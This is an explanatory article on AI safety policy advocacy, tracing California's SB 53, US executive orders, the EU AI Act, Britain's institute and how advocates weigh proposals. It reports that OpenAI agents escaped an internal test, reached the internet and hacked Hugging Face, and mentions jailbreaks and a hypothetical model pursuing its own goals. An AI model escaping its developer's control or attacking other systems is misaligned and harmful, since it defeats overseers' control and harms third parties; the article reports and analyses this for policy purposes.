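# Policy advocacy for advanced AI safety: choosing what to ask governments for and keeping their trust

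## Who asks governments for what, and how a request becomes policy

Policy advocacy for advanced AI safety means persuading governments to reduce the chance of severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Advocates may be paid lobbyists, researchers, company staff or volunteers. An ask is the specific action an advocate requests from a government, such as passing a law, funding an agency or signing a statement. Most asks concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They usually aim to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of mass casualties or comparable damage, though the threshold differs from bill to bill. Some advocates worry most about superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human ability across almost all intellectual work. Experts disagree about how large these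 dangers are, so advocates are asking for action from officials who cannot settle the dispute themselves.

### One request, from draft to enforcement

Advocates often ask governments to make companies report serious AI incidents. California has had such a rule since January 2026, and before becoming law it went through most of the stages where a request can fail.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required the largest developers to keep an emergency shutdown capability and undergo independent audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows the law or its own safety plan. Newsom then asked a group of academics to study the subject, and they published a report in June 2025. Wiener already had a smaller bill moving, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing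 cluster. In July he expanded it to include incident reporting. In *SB 53* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection trace this requirement to the academics' report.

A request normally has to get past a legislator's staff before any of this happens. The advocate brings an idea, preferably with draft text, and an aide decides whether the legislator hears about it. Many requests end there and leave no public trace. The rest need a legislator to carry them. California calls that legislator the bill's author and uses "sponsor" for the outside group behind it, whereas in Congress the sponsor is the legislator. SB 53 had three outside sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They worked openly, and in a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener asks for the committee's vote and then introduces witnesses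 from two of them.

The Senate passed the early bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, but opposition grew once it included duties for frontier developers. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the bill went onto the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file on August 20. The file holds bills that cost the state money, and a bill can die there without further debate. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that the committee's upcoming vote could defeat Wiener's effort for the second year in a row. The committee approved the bill 11 to 1.

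On September 5, a week before the session closed, Wiener accepted amendments that committee staff described as answers to the opposition's concerns. The amendments removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases that result in harm. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8. Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier bill, signed this one on September 29.

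The transparency law he signed requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state does not approve or block their models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties.

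A law can still fail at this stage, and problems with SB 53 soon appeared. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denied. A harder test came in the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision) had escaped an internal test, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. Yet a state emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a hack that injures nobody falls outside that clause. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled the bill, said it was unclear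 whether any company was complying at all.

The hack also opened a policy window, a short period in which an event makes a proposal much easier to pass. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting, outside evaluators and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Some of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting plan, released in November, would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). None of it binds anyone until legislators pass it, so the request is again at an early stage, though its prospects are better than in 2025.

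### The people involved and what worries them

Expert institutes study a problem and publish what they find, sometimes with recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma that most of them start from. Officials may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The report proposes treating SB 53, the California law, as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Professional lobbying groups tend to be less patient, because their job is to move particular bills. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against copying SB 53 nationally in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It objected that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney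 General's suspicions. Events in the summer of 2026 partly supported this objection. The public learned of the hack from OpenAI and from investigators whom OpenAI had chosen to admit, on terms that kept them from examining how well the company had responded.

Public campaigns try to persuade voters, who then press officials to act. A group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign this week, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law. Smaller campaigns can make very specific requests. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a grassroots group's web page, asks visitors to make three phone calls requesting a special legislative session on the governor's plan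 and an immediate cap on the use of AI to automate AI research. The plan's writers declined to recommend such a cap.

AI companies both support and oppose safety bills, and their positions change. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without it competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but after the hack they called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Company employees also act independently, and more than 1,000 of them signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. Funders, chiefly foundations and wealthy donors, support many of the nonprofit groups. They rarely appear at hearings but have a large say in which groups exist.

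Supporters of regulation share the belief that if governments wait for proof of the danger, they may not act until a disaster happens. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote his state's frontier AI bill, makes the case in terms of national security, where governments plan for an attack before it happens.

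Opponents include business associations, some technology companies and, on most issues, the Trump administration. Their most general worry is that rules will slow a useful technology and give China an advantage. Newsom made a similar argument about slowing the technology in his 2024 veto message, and added that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

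They also worry that early rules entrench large firms. A company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers, auditors and reporting staff, but a start-up may not be able to. Large companies may not even have to change much. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and many of its rivals already followed. Wiener's bill addressed this worry by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Three business associations then criticized that threshold in a joint letter to the committee, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build risky models too. Both complaints have merit, but no threshold satisfies both, because lowering it burdens small firms and raising it exempts some dangerous models.

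### Other routes, other governments

Much advocacy aims at legislation because it binds companies and stays in force after the people who passed it leave office, but it is slow to pass. Executive action is quicker, since a president or governor can direct agencies with a signature, but a successor can reverse it just as quickly, and it cannot create most new legal duties. It may also amount to no more than a promise. For example, the AI accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 rests largely on voluntary measures.

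Technical standards deserve more attention than they get. Bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization write detailed methods for testing and managing technology, and legislators often build on them. At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued that somebody has to define what an AI auditor would measure before anyone mandates an audit. The remaining route, international agreement, has so far produced mostly voluntary pledges, such as the safety commitments that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But pledges can matter later. In a California Senate press release, Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way of turning the companies' voluntary commitments into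 law.

The same ask meets different obstacles in different capitals. In Washington, a bill must clear committees in both chambers, and a broad bill may have to go through many. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split their wide-ranging 2026 AI package into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, opponents can use the filibuster to block most bills that lack 60 votes out of 100. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Advocates therefore often try to attach an ask to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization.

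State legislatures have fewer such barriers. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, and a law in California reaches companies whose products the whole world uses. The weakness of the state route is preemption: a federal law can remove the states' power to make or enforce their own rules on a subject. Congress can write its rule as a floor, on which states may build, or as a ceiling, which they may not exceed. Industry groups generally want one national standard in place of fifty. Many advocates fear that a weak federal law would wipe out stronger state ones. Preemption normally takes an act of Congress. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' funding, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states," as Lau, Tolentino and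 colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported. (California did the same thing one level down: SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.)

In the United Kingdom, the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so ministers can normally pass the bills they want and block those they oppose. British advocates therefore spend much of their effort on ministers, their advisers and civil servants. Backbench members and peers help by asking questions, proposing amendments and keeping attention on a subject.

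In the European Union, only the European Commission can formally propose most laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend the text, and both must approve it. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. Codes of practice and technical standards written after the vote supply much of the detail, so advocates who stop work when the law passes leave it to others to influence them.

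### Why charities hold back and super PACs do not

Many expert institutes in the United States are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, so the public partly subsidizes those gifts. Congress chose not to subsidize unlimited lobbying, so a charity may devote only an insubstantial part of its work to influencing legislation. Alternatively, it can opt for a cap on lobbying spending of 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its budget and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. It may not support or oppose candidates at all. Nonpartisan research does not count as lobbying, even when it reaches a view on a bill, provided that it presents the facts fully and fairly and does not urge readers to contact their legislators. This partly explains why institutes publish so many reports and leave the work of securing votes to others.

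An organization under section 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as it likes in pursuit of its mission and can do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. Advocates often run both a charity for research and education and a separate 501(c)(4) for lobbying, with its own accounts. Both AI companies and safety advocates have also put money into super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate that spending with candidates.

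### Why officials' trust matters

Credibility is how far an official relies on an advocate's statements, given the advocate's record, competence and motives. It matters a great deal in AI safety because officials have little else to judge by. A legislative aide may cover a dozen subjects, has only minutes for most of them, and cannot personally check whether a model could help to build a weapon. But the aide can remember whether the advocate's last claim turned out to be true. Forecasters call someone calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events occur. A campaigner who says that every new model will probably cause a catastrophe will soon be poorly calibrated.

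The field is also small, and people in it change jobs. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, one contributor had moved to the California agency that receives incident reports and two to Coefficient Giving, a large funder. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's expert group, had gone to Anthropic, and an outside adviser to the project had joined OpenAI. Because of such moves, an advocate will probably deal with the same people again in new roles, and an official has good reason to ask who pays the experts giving advice. The moves don't show that anyone's advice was bad.

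An accurate warning about a danger does not show that a particular bill is the right remedy, so advocates have to earn trust in both their warnings and their proposals. In 2024, eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 and called its concerns "hypothetical." After the OpenAI hack, Wiener said that events had proved the critics wrong, and he had a strong case that AI systems might escape their developers' control. But two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still thought federal regulation was the better course.

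### The position in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws (compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That leaves them four votes short of overcoming a filibuster and well short of overriding a veto by Trump, who has resisted binding rules. AP reported on December 4 that several bills, some bipartisan, were circulating in Congress without a clear consensus on which ideas a final law would include.

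## What the first campaigns asked for and what they got, 2023 to early 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months officials who had never thought much about AI wanted someone to explain it to them. This gave an audience to people who had worried about advanced AI for years. Over the next two years, they and the AI companies made a series of requests to governments in Washington, London and Brussels. The governments granted several quickly, but usually in a form that was voluntary or easy to reverse.

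### Two open letters and a Senate hearing

The first large campaign addressed companies before governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter also made less famous requests that look much more like later policy, including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

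Somebody shared the open letter on social media before the organizers were ready to launch it, and the list of signatories filled up with people who had never signed, as the institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

No lab paused and no government ordered a moratorium. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop. The institute still counted the letter a success. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it pointed out that the EU had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But these steps also followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the second of which came out eight days before the letter's date. The institute's 2025 statement, which about 134,000 people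 have signed, goes further than the letter and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more specific request at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The law firm Pillsbury counted Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported the idea of an agency.

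Congress never created the agency. The proposal suffered partly because of who had made it. Critics saw such proposals as regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. Some advocates kept asking anyway. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, the youth group that later co-sponsored SB 53 under the name Encode, published a joint letter with "AI Licensing" in its title. Federal policy has since moved away from licensing. President Trump's 2026 order on frontier AI, as printed in the Federal Register, states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The closest surviving idea in Congress is a section of the draft package by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it would license the auditors who check models. Developers would have to hire a licensed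 auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no pause, agency or law, which made it easy to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, among the signatories, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

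The organizers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to open up discussion of AI's most severe risks. They probably succeeded, because it became hard to claim that no serious AI scientist was worried about them. But the statement gave officials no policy to adopt and required nothing of the three company leaders, who all went on building more powerful models.

### The White House collects promises, then orders reports

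In the summer of 2023 the Biden administration asked the leading developers for voluntary commitments, and on July 21 it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They also promised to report their systems' limits publicly and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The administration said an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. It issued the order, but Congress did not pass the legislation.

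*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined later, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The scores may understate compliance, since a company can do the work and publish nothing about it. The researchers also found much of the commitments' wording so vague that it was unclear what would count as compliance. The White House had created no mechanism for monitoring the promises, so nobody in government was responsible for noticing if a company broke one.

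President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, went further by imposing requirements. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The government had to decide which models to cover before anyone knew what they could do, so it based coverage on the amount of computation used in training. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or individual calculations (Federal Register, 2023). A company training a model above that threshold had to tell the government how it was protecting the training process, who held the weights and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower.

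Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the reporting threshold for a model. These requirements came close to the pause letter's call for tracking capable systems and large pools of computing power. But the order gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

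Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. California's legislators later used the order's 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model in SB 53.

In June 2026 Trump signed a frontier AI order of his own. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in the order Trump had revoked, but that the focus had moved from general safety to cybersecurity and that companies can decline to take part. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the order works, because the White House finalized its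 testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on mistakes.

### London gets an institute but no law

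Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, attributes the summit and the institute to the senior safety advocates who had met Sunak repeatedly. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the political mood had turned, he calls them two of the movement's most notable early successes. Sunak had other reasons. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and he openly wanted Britain to become the home of AI safety regulation.

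The institute continued after Sunak lost the general election in July 2024. The winning Labour Party had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Labour's large majority gave it the votes to pass one, but ministers had not made it a priority. An advocate who had won the manifesto promise still had most of the work left to do.

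### Brussels passes a law that lasts

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law from this period that covers frontier models. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so its developer might have escaped most of the rules. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) recounts how safety advocates concentrated on closing this gap. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, but a version of the rules survived in the deal that lawmakers reached in December 2023.

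The EU AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

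Leicht thinks this came with serious drawbacks for the advocates. Near the end, the whole bill looked likely to fail, and they joined a broad coalition of civil society groups to save it. That associated them with a very large law full of provisions they had not asked for, many of them unpopular with industry and parties on the right. He calls the rules on general-purpose models valuable but doubts they will reach far as Europe's role in AI declines.

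Those rules have held up better than Biden's order. They have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine developers who break them. The code of practice that explains how to comply came out about two months late, and Meta refused to sign it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a longer delay for another part of the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It left the starting date for the general-purpose model rules unchanged.

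### After Paris, two institutes change their names

The change of mood became obvious at the Paris summit in February 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US equivalent, which the Biden administration had created in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

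Renaming the British institute changed little. By mid-2026 it had almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In the technical documents for their recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic both list flaws that the British institute found, but none from the US center.

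The US center also kept working at first. By May 2026 it had assessed more than 40 models, and all five major US developers had agreed to give it early access (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). But it had little protection against White House intervention. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. When the Commerce Department blocked access to two Anthropic models later that spring, the center had apparently tested one of them only days before, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter asking the White House to allow publication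 where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

By November the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics fear that this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others hope that it will bring the center more attention and money. Congress has never written the center into law, so any administration can redirect it or shut it down.

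In 2024, Leicht judged the safety institutes to be the best result of the period because they built expertise while provoking little opposition. He argued that advocates should have put more effort into securing the institutes' funding and legal status, and less into early regulation. The US center's troubles since then strongly support that argument. They also show that a testing body can keep its experts and its access to companies and still have little influence on what the government does.

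### The Center for AI Policy

Most of these requests went to presidents, prime ministers or company executives, but the Center for AI Policy took its proposals to Congress. Its main proposal was a licensing system for frontier AI, with independent auditors, stronger liability, rules on hardware security and emergency powers for the government. Its staff knew how ambitious this was, so they also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers. In two years they held 406 meetings with congressional staff.

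The center got modest results from this. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including one that widened the powers of a safety office. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and the House science committee linked to several of the endorsements. Its licensing proposal never became law. When the center ran out of money and closed in 2025, a former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much difference it had made.

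The staff partly blamed themselves. They had hired too quickly, which put some people in jobs that did not suit them and left the team short of technical expertise. They also disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early.

They blamed funders for the rest. A failed research project usually just wastes money, but a clumsy advocate can make an issue partisan or help lock in a bad rule, so funders demanded a standard that few advocacy groups could meet. The staff estimated that advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety spending, and that three people researched AI governance for every one who promoted it to officials. Tax law limited funding further, because many foundations cannot give to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group.

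These estimates come from people who wanted more money for advocacy. The former employee was fairly candid, though, and gave more weight to the center's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. The closure is weak evidence about lobbying Congress in general, because a badly run group can fail even with a sound strategy, and two years is a short time to pass any federal law.

### Why the briefings stopped working

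Leicht's explanation for the setbacks starts with how the early successes happened. In 2023 politicians readily admitted that they didn't understand AI. Experts who could explain it clearly were scarce, and those who worried about catastrophic risk could warn politicians about it while explaining AI to them. A minister's first serious conversation about AI was often with one of these experts.

Advocates could use that advantage only once. As officials learned about AI, many came to overestimate their understanding of it. They no longer wanted a neutral introduction, so advocates had to argue for particular policies against organized opponents, as lobbyists on other subjects do. Meanwhile, AI safety had acquired a reputation as Biden-era technology regulation. An aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and tell the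 boss before the meeting.

Leicht thought the movement was in an especially bad position because Republicans associated it with Democrats, who did not care about it enough to defend it. Voters told pollsters they favored safety rules but ranked the subject far below others. He warned that renaming safety "security" would fool nobody unless advocates also changed what they asked for.

The Center for AI Policy's executive director blamed advocates themselves for the party label, because they had relied on the Biden order. An executive order comes from one president and therefore one party, while a bill can have sponsors from both, and he thought advocates should have insisted on bipartisan sponsorship before backing anything. He also argued that the order did little for safety, since a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. Seriously reducing the risk would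 have required further laws, and going around Congress made those harder to get.

Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that many people expected Congress to do nothing for years, while the White House was willing to act at once. A duty to report bad test results also gives a company some reason to fix the problems first. It is also unclear whether Republicans would have co-sponsored anything as strong in 2023, although the hearing on licensing suggests that a few might have.

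If Leicht is right, advocates need to give up some of their old requests. The executive director's account suggests they could keep many of them and find Republican partners. He reported that Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the administration's position. Budd's letter and Trump's 2026 order fit that account fairly well. Leicht's expectation that Democrats would not make AI safety a priority in 2026 has also held up poorly, given their plans for the new Congress. But the Center for AI Policy sought support from both parties and still got none of its own proposals passed, so its director's method remains unproven.

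### How much credit advocates deserve

Advocacy may have had very little to do with Trump's change of course. A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the June 2026 order to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Officials who had ignored years of warnings about such capabilities responded once models had them.

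The same difficulty affects the whole record from 2023. ChatGPT made AI a political issue worldwide, and governments would have responded in some way even without open letters. Companies also had their own reasons to cooperate, since a voluntary commitment looks responsible, requires little and may delay a law. Leicht suspected in 2024 that the advocacy had barely improved the odds of a comprehensive safety law by 2028, because smaller harms would have alarmed officials in time anyway. Leicht also suspected that it had helped opponents organize.

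Timing sometimes helps to separate these causes. EU governments agreed a position on the AI Act that covered general-purpose AI on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but they had been working on drafts of those provisions since 2021. ChatGPT therefore cannot have been the source of the idea, though it very likely helped to keep it under consideration. In Britain, the timing suggests that ChatGPT had more influence, and public excitement explains why Sunak wanted to do something about AI in 2023. But the content of his response points to the advocates, because public excitement doesn't explain why he chose a summit on extreme risks and a laboratory to test for them when he could have announced a fund for start-ups.

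## Comparing proposals: would it reduce risk, and can it pass?

The Center for AI Policy spent two years promoting a licensing system that never became law, while the groups behind SB 53 accepted a much weaker bill that did. Asking for less can make a law easier to pass, but a weak law may barely reduce the danger, and its advocates could have spent those years on something better. Advocates therefore have to estimate both how much a measure would reduce the risk if it became law and how likely it is to pass.

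### Nine things to ask for

Most proposals for frontier AI are versions of nine measures, listed here roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Ask | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Companies hiding accidents and warning signs |
| Published safety plans | Companies releasing powerful models with no plan for the dangers, or quietly dropping the plan they had |
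| Independent audits | Companies claiming to follow a plan that they ignore |
| Government testing | Officials learning of a dangerous ability only after a model's release |
| Liability | Companies taking risks whose costs fall on other people |
| Chip controls | Hostile states and untracked developers getting the hardware to train dangerous models |
| Emergency shutdown powers | A dangerous model running on because nobody has the authority to stop it |
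| Approval before training or release | A developer deciding alone that its model is safe enough |
| A ban | Anyone building an AI that people cannot control |

The order is approximate. An emergency power that officials never use costs a developer little, while strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, could bankrupt it.

Serious bills usually combine several of these measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives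 Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

Anthropic has also circulated a bill that would let the government block a model, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes narrow conditions for doing so. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. Advocates would miss most of the difference between these bills if they compared only the headings.

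### Would it do any good?

The first question is whether a proposal would reduce the risk, which an advocate can only judge against a particular danger. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a forum post whose author has since changed some of these views, describes a rule that fails this test. In its example, lawmakers require developers to prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. A developer spends $2 billion solving the problem and carries on training stronger systems, until one of them starts pursuing goals of its own. The rule works well against criminals who want a model's help, but it does nothing about loss of control, which is the danger the advocate feared.

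A rule also needs somebody who can detect violations and punish them. When the Center for AI Policy showed its licensing bill to congressional staff, they often asked which department would run the new office. NIST, the federal standards institute, seemed the natural choice, but the center learned from people there that NIST does not regulate anyone and did not want to start. A bill that put NIST in charge of policing developers would have failed on enforceability. The center concluded that the Commerce Department needed a new regulatory office, and all three of the current bills would create one there.

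A good ask should also be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, because nobody can forecast its speed well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, found estimates spread over decades. In the latest large survey of experts, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while some company leaders expected human-level AI within one to four years. The audits that Wiener cut from SB 53 would have started in 2030, so they might have worked well under slow progress but could have come too late under fast progress. Aggressive near-term safety requirements have the opposite weakness, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, they make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon.

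Because the forecasts are so uncertain, some rules will turn out to be wrong, and it matters how easily a government can correct them. Staff who read the Center for AI Policy's bill complained that its computing thresholds would soon be out of date. A law that sets such a threshold is hard to correct if it gives nobody the authority to change the number. The center's answer was an office of standards that would keep revising the thresholds. Its executive director also argued that a rule protects people until it becomes outdated. That is true as long as the rule does no harm afterward, but it can do harm if legislators come to believe they have already dealt with the subject.

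Side effects are harder to predict, and three come up repeatedly in debates about AI. One is racing, because officials who hear that a technology is dangerous may decide that they need it before anyone else gets it. According to the forum post, intelligence agencies will pay far more attention to claims about what AI can do than to claims about its risks. A proposal to reserve the best hacking models for trusted government users would fail on this count if it persuaded several governments to build better ones.

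Rules can also entrench large firms, which is the worry behind SB 53's revenue threshold. Requiring an annual outside audit of every developer would have this effect. Sarma and colleagues add that barriers to openly shared models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. The Center for AI Policy's executive director responded to concerns about the cost of audits by saying that a company spending a billion dollars on computing can spend a million on an audit. That argument works for frontier developers but not for start-ups, so it supports an audit law with a size threshold.

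Concentrated power is dangerous in governments too. Under Trump's 2026 order, no outsider checks the NSA director's decisions. Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring a judge's agreement. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have made the regulator publish any exemptions it granted and let citizens formally challenge its decisions. Such checks make abuse harder, but they may also slow the government down in an emergency.

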